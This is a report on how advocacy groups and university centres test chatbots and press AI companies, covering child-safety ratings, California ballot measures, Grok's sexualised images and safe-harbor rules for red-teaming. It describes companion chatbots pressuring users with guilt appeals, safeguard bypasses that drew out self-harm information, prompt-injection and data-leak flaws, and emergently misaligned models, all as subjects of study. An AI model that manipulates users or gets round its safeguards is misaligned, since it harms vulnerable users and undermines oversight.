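Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports and publish how many it receives, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix the problems. To be useful, the count would have to include each report from the day it is sent, before anyone knows the outcome. FLARE-AI creates a standard record at that point but keeps no copies, which protects its users, so the count will depend on the organisations that receive the reports.

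## How advocacy groups have used condemnation and partnership

Advocacy groups publish most of what they do, so their dealings with AI companies leave a dated record, which private reports usually don't. A case history built from that record can show the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time. It can also rule out some explanations, since a report cannot have caused a change that came before it. But it can't show what a company would have done if the group had stayed quiet or chosen the other strategy, and people may have had reasons they didn't give publicly. Common Sense Media has moved back and forth between partnership and condemnation, while CCDH has relied almost entirely on exposure.

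### Common Sense Media as partner and critic

Common Sense Media is an American non-profit best known for telling parents which films and games suit which ages. In January 2024, it announced a partnership with OpenAI to write AI guidelines and educational materials, and to select family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store (Common Sense Media, 2024). The announcement did not mention safety tests or early access to models. OpenAI mainly gained an association with a name that parents trusted.

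Common Sense Media continued to rate AI products. For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion chatbots, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. In August 2025, CBS News reported that the group rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, with enough guardrails to make it safer than the companion chatbots.

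Common Sense Media and OpenAI, however, were on opposite sides of a California bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met safety requirements. Common Sense sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". On 22 October, the group filed a ballot initiative to put similar rules to voters.

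The next day, Common Sense Media (2025) raised ChatGPT's rating to "High Risk". The announcement was milder than the rating. The group credited OpenAI with "meaningful progress", including new parental controls, and called ChatGPT valuable for learning. It mainly warned against using the chatbot for emotional support. In its tests, alerts to parents about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, got the worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

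ChatGPT's rating therefore got worse just as the group was saying that the product had improved. The model had changed since the earlier rating, and the group may also have changed its tests or decided that it had been too lenient. The new rating came one day after the ballot filing, which was convenient for the campaign, although the group must have started testing well before then. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) and the Brainstorm lab found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. According to the full report, the chatbots handled short, clear prompts well but missed warning signs as conversations grew longer. Politics is a less likely explanation for this result, because a group that only wanted to punish OpenAI had no need to criticise three of its competitors.

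### The merged ballot measure

In December 2025 OpenAI proposed its own ballot measure, which largely repeated existing California law. According to CalMatters, under the terms of both OpenAI's measure and a stricter rival, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one. The office of Senator Padilla, who had written the existing law, called OpenAI's measure a deceptive attempt to freeze future regulation.

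On 9 January 2026 Common Sense and OpenAI merged the two measures. The new version would have required companies to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings for minors and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them. But it dropped bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Families also lost the right to sue under the measure. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the state attorney general would enforce it instead. The original had set statutory damages for harm caused by chatbots, according to Ballotpedia. OpenAI was already facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions, so it probably valued this concession most.

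Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained the merger to KQED by saying that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that OpenAI needed such trust for its "societal license" to operate. Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense, told KQED that he wanted child-safety rules enacted by whatever combination of strategies worked. In the joint announcement, he said that competing measures would have confused voters.

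LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a critical letter to lawmakers from two other advocacy groups, which had sponsored earlier AI laws. The groups argued that the measure protected children only against narrowly defined "severe harms", which left out much emotional distress. John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, objected that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the groups that had been lobbying together. Bennett also feared that the legislature could not easily strengthen the rules later, since changes would need a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds requirement was more flexible than the default for California initiatives, which requires another public vote, but an ordinary law would have been easier to change than either.

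The way OpenAI paid for the campaign caused more distrust. A state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), lists the company as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a $10 million pledge and says that the coalition's outreach did not disclose who was paying. The filing was public, but few people check such records before responding to a children's charity. Some groups gave their support without knowing about OpenAI's funding, and according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, one non-profit leader was left with "a very grimy feeling".

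By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to pursue the measure. In March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) endorsed new chatbot legislation by three California lawmakers. OpenAI announced its support for the bill, SB 1119, on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could be liable if they fail to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

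OpenAI opposed a chatbot bill in 2025 and supported one in 2026, and the merger may have helped change its position. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presents the company's support as a continuation of its work on the ballot measure. Both the measure and the bill include age checks, independent audits and limits on advertising. After endorsing these rules in January, OpenAI would have found it awkward to fight them in August. But the company was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families and a public that strongly favoured regulation. Critics of the merger were right that the legislature could pass a law without it, but they can't show that Newsom would have signed one over OpenAI's objections, since the bill it opposed in 2025 had failed.

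### An institute that its subjects help to fund

In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test the AI products that children use and publish the results. The institute compares its work to car crash tests. It also plans to build open-source tests that developers can run on their own models, a constructive element in a mostly public programme. The Brainstorm lab is one of its partners. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, puts its annual budget at $20 million.

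Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists contribute to that budget. The institute says that funders have no control over its published results, and current employees of funders cannot join its board of advisers. That rule does not remove the incentive to keep a large donor satisfied.

The ratings Common Sense had published by the launch show no obvious favouritism. It rated Claude a moderate risk, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for schools high risks, and Grok unacceptable. Google and xAI were not among the announced funders, so the funders' products did slightly better on average. But four ratings are too few to reveal a pattern, and the products could easily differ in how risky they are. Bruce Reed, who heads AI work at Common Sense, told Hendrix that the companies it rates yell at it all the time.

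Reed also said that the institute would provide evidence but not do advocacy, and would leave campaigns to its parent organisation. Five months later, the institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and learning features that it switches on for accounts of users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute had coincidentally finished a large test of ChatGPT for teenagers the day before, and it repeated the same prompts from 25 August to 28 September. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch.

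For the mental-health part, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that replies to 201 of the 390 prompts should include a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account.

| ChatGPT's response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
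| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals, up from 23% before. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions is about 20 prompts and harder to attribute to chance. It was steepest for depression, where the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For substance use, that share rose from 4% to 58%.

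The institute also has five "red lines", severe harms for which it expects a product to recognise at least 95% of the prompts that call for help. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on disordered eating, and on psychosis and mania. These failures predated the launch. The share of responses that gave a resource stayed at 88% for suicide and self-harm, and rose from 78% to 83% for eating disorders. A company could reach 95% by attaching a hotline to almost every response, but the institute warned that teenagers may stop reading such referrals. It found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention disorders that did not need one.

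Many of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound, and sometimes better than before. When a teenager described being in danger from another person, it reliably suggested a trusted adult. It responded less well to the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself. When one tester worried about talking to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

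The learning controls were easy to get around. Parents could set hours when new chats opened in a tutoring mode, but a teenager could leave that mode by making a small edit to a message. ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

#### The dispute over parental alerts

The most alarming finding concerned OpenAI's alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Older test accounts, which had discussed such topics for weeks, produced four alerts in total. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what the teenager wrote.

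OpenAI offered another explanation when the institute showed it a draft for factual review. It said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, which would also explain why only the old accounts produced any. The institute stood by its interpretation and answered that some of its new accounts had been linked for longer, but it did not say how many. Ten such accounts would rule out OpenAI's explanation, whereas one would show very little. In the nine days between the end of testing and publication, the institute could have settled the matter by linking a dozen accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

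This objection applies less to results from the older accounts. After the launch, one account that had been linked to a parent's for weeks received 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and the parent got two alerts. OpenAI may have designed the system not to repeat alerts on the same subject, but a parent who got one message about suicide would not have known that the conversations continued.

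#### OpenAI's other objections

Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, set out the rest of OpenAI's response:

- **Age prediction:** Testers with accounts registered to 19-year-olds repeatedly said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and relies on several signals. The institute tested for only seven days, so this objection is a strong one. Still, a child can come to harm in two weeks, and OpenAI acknowledges that the interim protections are weaker.
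- **Crisis referrals:** OpenAI says that its own, much larger data show hotline resources appearing more often for users under 18. Both findings could be true, since real teenagers do not write the institute's 201 prompts. But the institute says OpenAI has published no data on individual safety features that would let outsiders check.
- **Tutoring hours:** OpenAI says that it deliberately let teenagers leave the tutoring mode, after consulting education experts and teenagers. The two sides agree about how the feature behaves and disagree about what a parental control should do.

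According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate". This objection could apply to the test with new accounts, but it does not affect the referral figures, because a chatbot's answers don't depend on whether alerts to parents are working.

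The institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen features may not have caused the differences. It also acknowledged that it did not measure how often its testers agreed when they scored the answers.

OpenAI made one change before publication, editing a help page to tell parents about the three-hour delay. This was useful because a worried parent might link the accounts during a crisis and expect the alerts to work immediately. The change came from the draft review, the constructive part of the process. The institute's head, Tom Siegel, was still telling interviewers in November that teenagers could easily bypass the parental controls and study mode, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026).

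### Whether partnership softened the criticism

Common Sense's ratings of ChatGPT became harsher both when its relations with OpenAI got worse and after they had improved again:

| Date | Relationship with OpenAI | Rating of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Partner on educational materials | Moderate risk |
| October 2025 | Opponent on state legislation | High risk |
| October 2026 | Former ally on a ballot measure, and recipient of OpenAI Foundation money | Unacceptable risk |

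This is good evidence that the money did not buy a lenient rating in 2026. It is weaker evidence that the product got worse, since the institute had added new tests and warns against using the ratings to measure change. The "moderate" rating of August 2025 is the most likely case of leniency. CCDH published a much more critical report on ChatGPT that month, while Common Sense was still OpenAI's partner. But Common Sense was comparing ChatGPT with companion chatbots, which it considered far more dangerous, and that may fully explain the rating.

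Funding can also push a group to be harsher on a donor. A rater that takes a company's money has to convince parents that it is independent, and rating that company harshly is one of the few ways to do so. The institute might therefore have been too harsh rather than too kind, which is another reason to consider OpenAI's objections.

The partnership had a clearer effect on the group's political demands. Common Sense dropped its demands for a right of families to sue and a ban on sexually explicit chatbots for minors in exchange for OpenAI's support. It may have considered this a good trade for rules that would otherwise have faced an expensive opposition campaign. The product ratings, where Common Sense had nothing to negotiate, show no similar concession.

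It is less certain that the partnership gave the criticism more force. Lehane had praised the group's credibility with parents in January, so OpenAI could hardly dismiss it as hostile in October and attacked its methods instead. But news coverage mentioned the money from OpenAI, which gives sceptical readers a reason to doubt the group whatever it concludes. The partnership also provided little technical access. The institute used accounts that anyone could have opened, and it was still asking OpenAI for access to products before release.

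The new California law may strengthen the criticism more than the partnership did. Once operators are legally required to alert parents about threats of self-harm, evidence that alerts don't arrive could point to a violation. An accurate re-test of the new accounts would then be much more valuable than another rating.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate

CCDH staff use a product as an ordinary customer would, count the harmful results and release the count to the press. The group does not sell advice to the companies it studies or write policy with them. For the August 2025 report on ChatGPT, staff posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. OpenAI replied that some conversations shift into more sensitive territory and that its work was ongoing, but it did not say when it would fix the problems, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

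OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September, less than four weeks after CCDH's report. Adam Raine's parents had sued the company for wrongful death a week earlier, on 26 August, and such a lawsuit is a much greater threat to a company than a critical report. CCDH's tests may still have influenced how reporters and lawmakers understood the case, because they suggested that Raine's experience was not unique. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. CCDH's report was at most one of several possible causes of that inquiry.

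#### The count of Grok images

The order of events is easier to interpret in the case of Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so outsiders could see them without xAI's help.

| Date (January 2026) | Event |
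|---|---|
| First days | News organisations report on the images |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep documents about Grok |
| 9 | X limits image requests in public posts to paying users |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | The British regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
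| 22 | CCDH publishes its count |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. About 65% were sexualised, which suggests a total of roughly three million. The sample included 101 images that appeared to be sexualised images of children, which CCDH extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from pictures adds uncertainty.

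The count included people in swimwear, and CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it couldn't say how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. *The New York Times* published a narrower estimate on the same day, finding that at least 1.8 million images, or 41% of those from nine days, were sexualised pictures of women. The two estimates differ a lot, but both strongly suggest that the problem went beyond a few isolated abuses.

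The count can't have caused X's two restrictions, because both came before it. The journalists who first reported the images, the people who complained about them, and the governments that threatened or blocked the service are much more likely to have caused those changes. The European investigation opened four days after the count, but the Commission had already been collecting evidence for more than two weeks. CCDH measured the scale of the problem, which may help regulators set penalties or justify new rules. It also preserved evidence of what had happened before the company changed its product.

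The restrictions were also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced them, it still produced sexualised pictures for most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not consented. CCDH would have had more influence over this fix if it had repeated its count in February and published the difference.

Public exposure suited this case unusually well. X had previously sued CCDH, so the group had no working relationship to lose. The images were already public, and publishing a count of them could not help anyone make more. An embargo would have kept the people in the photographs from learning the scale of the problem while the company decided what to do.

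### A group that rejects shared rule-writing

Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group that takes no corporate donations, goes further than CCDH and opposes letting AI developers help write child-safety rules. When OpenAI dropped the merged ballot measure, Fairplay (2026) and the youth-led group Encode AI issued a joint statement calling the measure "ill-conceived". They promised to oppose any legislation that copied it, because "we cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids."

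In a March letter summarised by EPIC (2026), a Washington privacy group, a coalition gave fuller reasons. It argued that the measure protected children too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue. It also cited at least seven lawsuits over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, and argued that a company with that record should not set the terms of its own regulation. A company that helps to write a law can leave out the provisions that would cost it most, and the right to sue disappeared from this measure during the negotiation.

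However, the refusal may lead to rules that require ineffective measures, because OpenAI knows more than any outsider about what its systems detect and how often they fail. Regulators can demand this information without letting a company help draft the rules, but they need the legal power and staff to do so.

Fairplay and its allies probably helped to end the ballot measure. They had promised to campaign against it, and OpenAI abandoned the measure within about five weeks of announcing it. Their resistance may also have had a radical flank effect, making Common Sense a more attractive partner for OpenAI, although the timing fits this poorly because the organised opposition was a reaction to the merger.

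### What these groups want besides a fix

A company can't satisfy most of these groups by fixing one flaw. Common Sense wanted independent audits and limits on advertising even for chatbots that give good crisis advice. EPIC and its allies want families to be able to sue when something goes wrong, and a company can't give them that by changing its product. Quickly fixing a published flaw may also weaken the campaign for a law, since lawmakers can then say the problem has gone away.

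Some groups want the product off the market, at least for certain users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's first recommendation is that OpenAI turn off teenagers' access until independent tests confirm that the safety features work. Common Sense advises against any use of companion chatbots by people under 18, so improving the chatbots' behavior would not meet its objection. Companies have little reason to negotiate over such a demand, because they would lose the whole market segment by agreeing.

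Warnings to users can work without the company's agreement. A parent who reads that alerts are unreliable can check on a child in person that evening, even if OpenAI never changes anything. As a warning, the October assessment may have succeeded on the day it appeared. But parents act on a warning before anyone has resolved the disputes about it. If the alerts do work after three hours, a parent who disconnects them as useless has lost some protection. An advocacy group therefore needs to be more careful about accuracy in a public warning than in a private report, where the company's engineers can check the finding before anyone relies on it.

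Researchers who give a finding to an advocacy group should expect the group to use it for these wider purposes. A researcher who only wants a flaw repaired may be surprised to see the finding used in a campaign to withdraw the product. The same group may seem too willing to compromise to a researcher who thinks the product should not exist in its present form. Common Sense and OpenAI negotiated the terms of the merged ballot measure, and the clinicians who had tested the chatbots had no public role in the negotiation.

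## How academic centres have positioned themselves

University researchers test AI products as closely as any advocacy group, but they disagree about what to do with the results. Since 2024, a coalition around MIT, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has tried to agree with companies on rules for outside testing and reporting. Other centres refuse money from technology companies and ask whether some products should exist at all. Many researchers who test chatbots belong to neither group and decide what to do one study at a time.

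### The safe harbor proposal

The coalition began as a response to the leading chatbots' terms of use, which prohibited jailbreaks and the production of hate speech or other abusive material, with no clear exception for people studying these failures. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper describes one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how common or justified the suspensions were.

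"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments to good-faith researchers. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue them under two American laws, against unauthorised access to computers and against bypassing the technical protection of copyrighted works. It would also waive its own terms of service for the research. Under the second, a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, let independent reviewers assess requests for access, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Without the second commitment, a company that had promised not to sue could still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

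In return for legal protection, researchers would test only the systems a company had listed, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would also follow coordinated disclosure, reporting vulnerabilities promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research in 2024, but both reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, against rules published in advance. Someone who used a model to cause harm would have broken those rules and get no protection.

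The technical promise is harder to keep, because a request for weapon instructions looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. The coalition suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary of this kind for Meta's social media data. The arrangement would suit academics better than people like the artist in the Midjourney case, who would have to find an institution willing to vouch for them. Both groups would benefit from an independent appeal after a suspension.

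In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). But even if a company accepted every term, only governments could protect researchers from criminal charges, which can arise from deliberately producing certain illegal images.

### A standard way to report flaws

A year later the coalition published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which deals with what happens after a researcher has found something. Its 34 authors included people affiliated with Google, Microsoft and the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel describe four proposals:

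- **A standard flaw report.** It identifies the system, the time of the test and the policy that the behaviour violates, and explains how to reproduce it. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answers appear.
- **Rules of conduct for researchers.** A checklist covers both the testing and the reporting.
- **Disclosure programmes at companies.** Each company would publish a policy that covers safety as well as security, protect people who follow it, and let them report anonymously and stay in contact during the repair.
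- **A coordination centre.** It would send each report to every affected developer, host, app maker and agency, set a delay before publication and handle requests to extend it.

The failure rate is probably the most useful item in the report. A company can dismiss one bad answer as a fluke, but it would have to repeat the test to dispute a rate. The researcher can also measure the rate again after a fix. The coordination centre would spare researchers duplicate filing, a problem Longpre and colleagues later built FLARE-AI to reduce.

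Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also asks governments to favour AI systems that outsiders have evaluated when deciding which to buy. This would give companies a commercial reason to give researchers access, which most of the other proposals do not.

The coalition uses both constructive and critical strategies. Some of its members also run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks companies by name, and the open letter was a form of public pressure.

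### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. This is unusually clear evidence that a proposal changed a company's policy, and the change came before the open letter could have put pressure on the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported in June that several other companies did not intend to change their policies until a government compelled them. In February 2025 Stanford HAI still reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, though its brief relied on the 2024 review of their policies.

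In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne launched a standard promise that any company can adopt, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from its terms of service, agrees not to sue researchers for it, and agrees to confirm that the work was legitimate if someone else sues. The statement has no procedure for appealing account suspensions. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

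The disclosure programmes have improved in places. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts some flaws that are not security holes, as the coalition had recommended. For planted instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, it requires the reported behaviour to occur at least half the time. This threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it excludes some dangerous flaws, such as an agent leaking private data in one attempt out of ten. Of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forms that Longpre and colleagues examined in the FLARE-AI survey, only Anthropic's allowed anonymous reports.

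The broadest commitment came through European law. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits companies to no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow rules much like the coalition's. A company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), well short of the 90 days the coalition had been prepared to give.

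The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the code, and xAI as a signatory of its safety chapter. Meta is not listed. The code's promise of protection covers only "systemic risks" from the most advanced models. The companies choose the evaluators but must publish their criteria. A psychologist who opens an ordinary account and finds bad crisis advice probably gets no protection. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, has asked for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in later versions.

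It is unclear how much the coalition influenced the code, whose drafters took comments from many groups. Companies made their most extensive promise when the law gave them a reason to, which fits what they had told Klyman and colleagues. No company has adopted the whole package, and the coordination centre does not exist, although FLARE-AI now does a small part of what the centre would do.

### Centres that keep their distance

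The best-known critical institutes have either left their universities or never belonged to one. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, used to be at New York University, and the foundation Luminate recorded a grant to it there in *The AI Now Institute*. The institute has been independent since mid-2022. It is funded by foundation grants and accepts no donations from corporations, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable".

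Timnit Gebru, a co-author of Gender Shades, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to work outside universities and industry, according to Code for Science and Society. DAIR calls itself "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". Its stated principles are to use AI for people's benefit where possible, to caution against potential harms, and to "block it when it creates more harm than good".

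The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin holds similar views. Trinity announced at the launch that the lab, led by Abeba Birhane, would audit specific models and datasets and hold "powerful entities" accountable for technological harms. The MacArthur Foundation reports that the lab has since studied what the terms of use of six generative AI services mean for European consumers. Trinity's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* describes a classification, published by the lab in 2026, of how large AI companies influence their own regulation.

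Much of the difference between these centres and the coalition comes from what they study. The coalition works on flaws that a company could in principle repair. Corporate influence on regulation is not that kind of flaw, and reporting it to the company responsible would achieve little, so AI Now mostly addresses legislators and allied groups. One of its staff testified before New York's city council in October 2026.

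A researcher can refuse a company's money without refusing all contact with it. None of the statements by AI Now or DAIR rules out privately reporting a dangerous flaw. Gebru's own Gender Shades audit began with private notice to the companies.

Foundation money also makes institutes dependent on their funders. The grants to DAIR listed in the Ford Foundation's *General Support* and the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* each cover less than two years, so the institute has to keep its funders interested. At DAIR's launch, Gebru told The Washington Post that even independent institutes depend on their funders, and pointed out that technology billionaires are also prominent in philanthropy. Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024) names three sources for the Dublin lab's initial grant of nearly €1.5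 million. Two of them, Luminate and an initiative of the Omidyar Group, trace back to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. He does not run an AI developer, so the conflict of interest is much weaker than with money from OpenAI or Google.

### What happened after university teams tested chatbots

Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested how six widely available language models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. In *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!* (2025), they report that a user could bypass the safeguards and get detailed harmful information even after stating an intention to self-harm. They notified the companies and say they received only automatic acknowledgements.

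No public re-test shows whether the companies fixed the problems Schoene and Canca found. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, but other pressures on the company explain the decision at least as well. The case resembles Barton-Cooper's unanswered email to xAI, except that the Northeastern team had a university affiliation, which does not seem to have helped.

A report of a security flaw got a better reception. In 2024 a team led from the University of California, San Diego found a way to make chatbots, including Mistral's, leak personal information from a conversation. Mistral told *Wired* that it had fixed the problem, and the researchers confirmed that the company had disabled one of the chatbot's functions. Two cases prove little, but they fit Piao and colleagues' broader finding that company rules are far more open to reports of data leaks than to reports of harmful answers.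 Mistral could also solve its problem by disabling a function, which a company can't do to fix how a chatbot talks about suicide.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. In roughly two out of five cases, the chatbot answered the user's goodbye with a guilt appeal, a hint that the user would miss something or another form of emotional pressure. In experiments, such replies made people continue chatting for up to 14 times as long, so a company might not want to fix this behaviour. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, and few enjoyed it.

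When *Wired* asked the companies about the study, Replika said that its product lets users log off easily and that it would engage with the researchers. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the paper, so the people who answered for the company had probably not received a detailed private report. Neither company promised to change the farewells. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, showed no manipulation of this kind, which is evidence that a companion chatbot can work without it.

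### When publication itself helped developers

Some findings are more useful to developers once everyone can read them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues from the non-profit Truthful AI and several universities further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics or human beings. Yet the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model did not. When the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

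Betley and colleagues could not fully explain the result and published it as an open problem. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that some patterns of activity inside the model grew stronger as it became misaligned, including one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Monitoring this pattern could give early warning during training. They also found that further training on about 120 examples of correct code reversed the effect.

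Publication let many independent researchers, and other developers whose models showed the same behaviour, study it at the same time, although OpenAI might have done the same work after a private report. Publication also posed little safety risk. The problem arose only after someone had retrained the model, so ordinary ChatGPT users were not exposed, and the paper gave criminals little they could use. An embargo would mainly have prevented people who could help explain the result from studying it.

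The same reasoning does not apply to the Northeastern study, where full prompts could have helped a person in crisis get dangerous information.

### Does fixing flaws make harmful products easier to sell?

Some academics object to helping companies at all, even when the help would work. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made a version of this argument in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), warning that efforts to remove bias from face recognition distract people from asking whether anyone should build such systems, and that a system which recognises everyone equally well is a more powerful tool for surveillance. Os Keyes and colleagues turned the objection into satire in *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), which carefully applies the usual standards of fairness, accountability and transparency to an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into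 food.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The product does harm that repairing the flaw would not remove.
2. The known flaw discourages some people from buying or permitting the product.
3. A repair removes this obstacle, so more people use the product.
4. The harm from the additional use is greater than the harm the repair prevents.
5. Researchers should therefore not help with the repair.

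The fourth step usually decides the matter, and what it requires can be calculated. Let f be the harm the flaw does to each user, h the harm per user that remains after the repair, minus the product's benefits, and g the proportion by which the repair increases use. The repair reduces total harm if g × h is smaller than f.

| Invented example | Harm from the flaw (f) | Remaining net harm (h) | Growth in use at which the repair stops helping (f/h) |
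|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that misses signs of suicide risk | 10 | 5 | 200% |
| A face-recognition system for mass surveillance | 2 | 20 | 10% |

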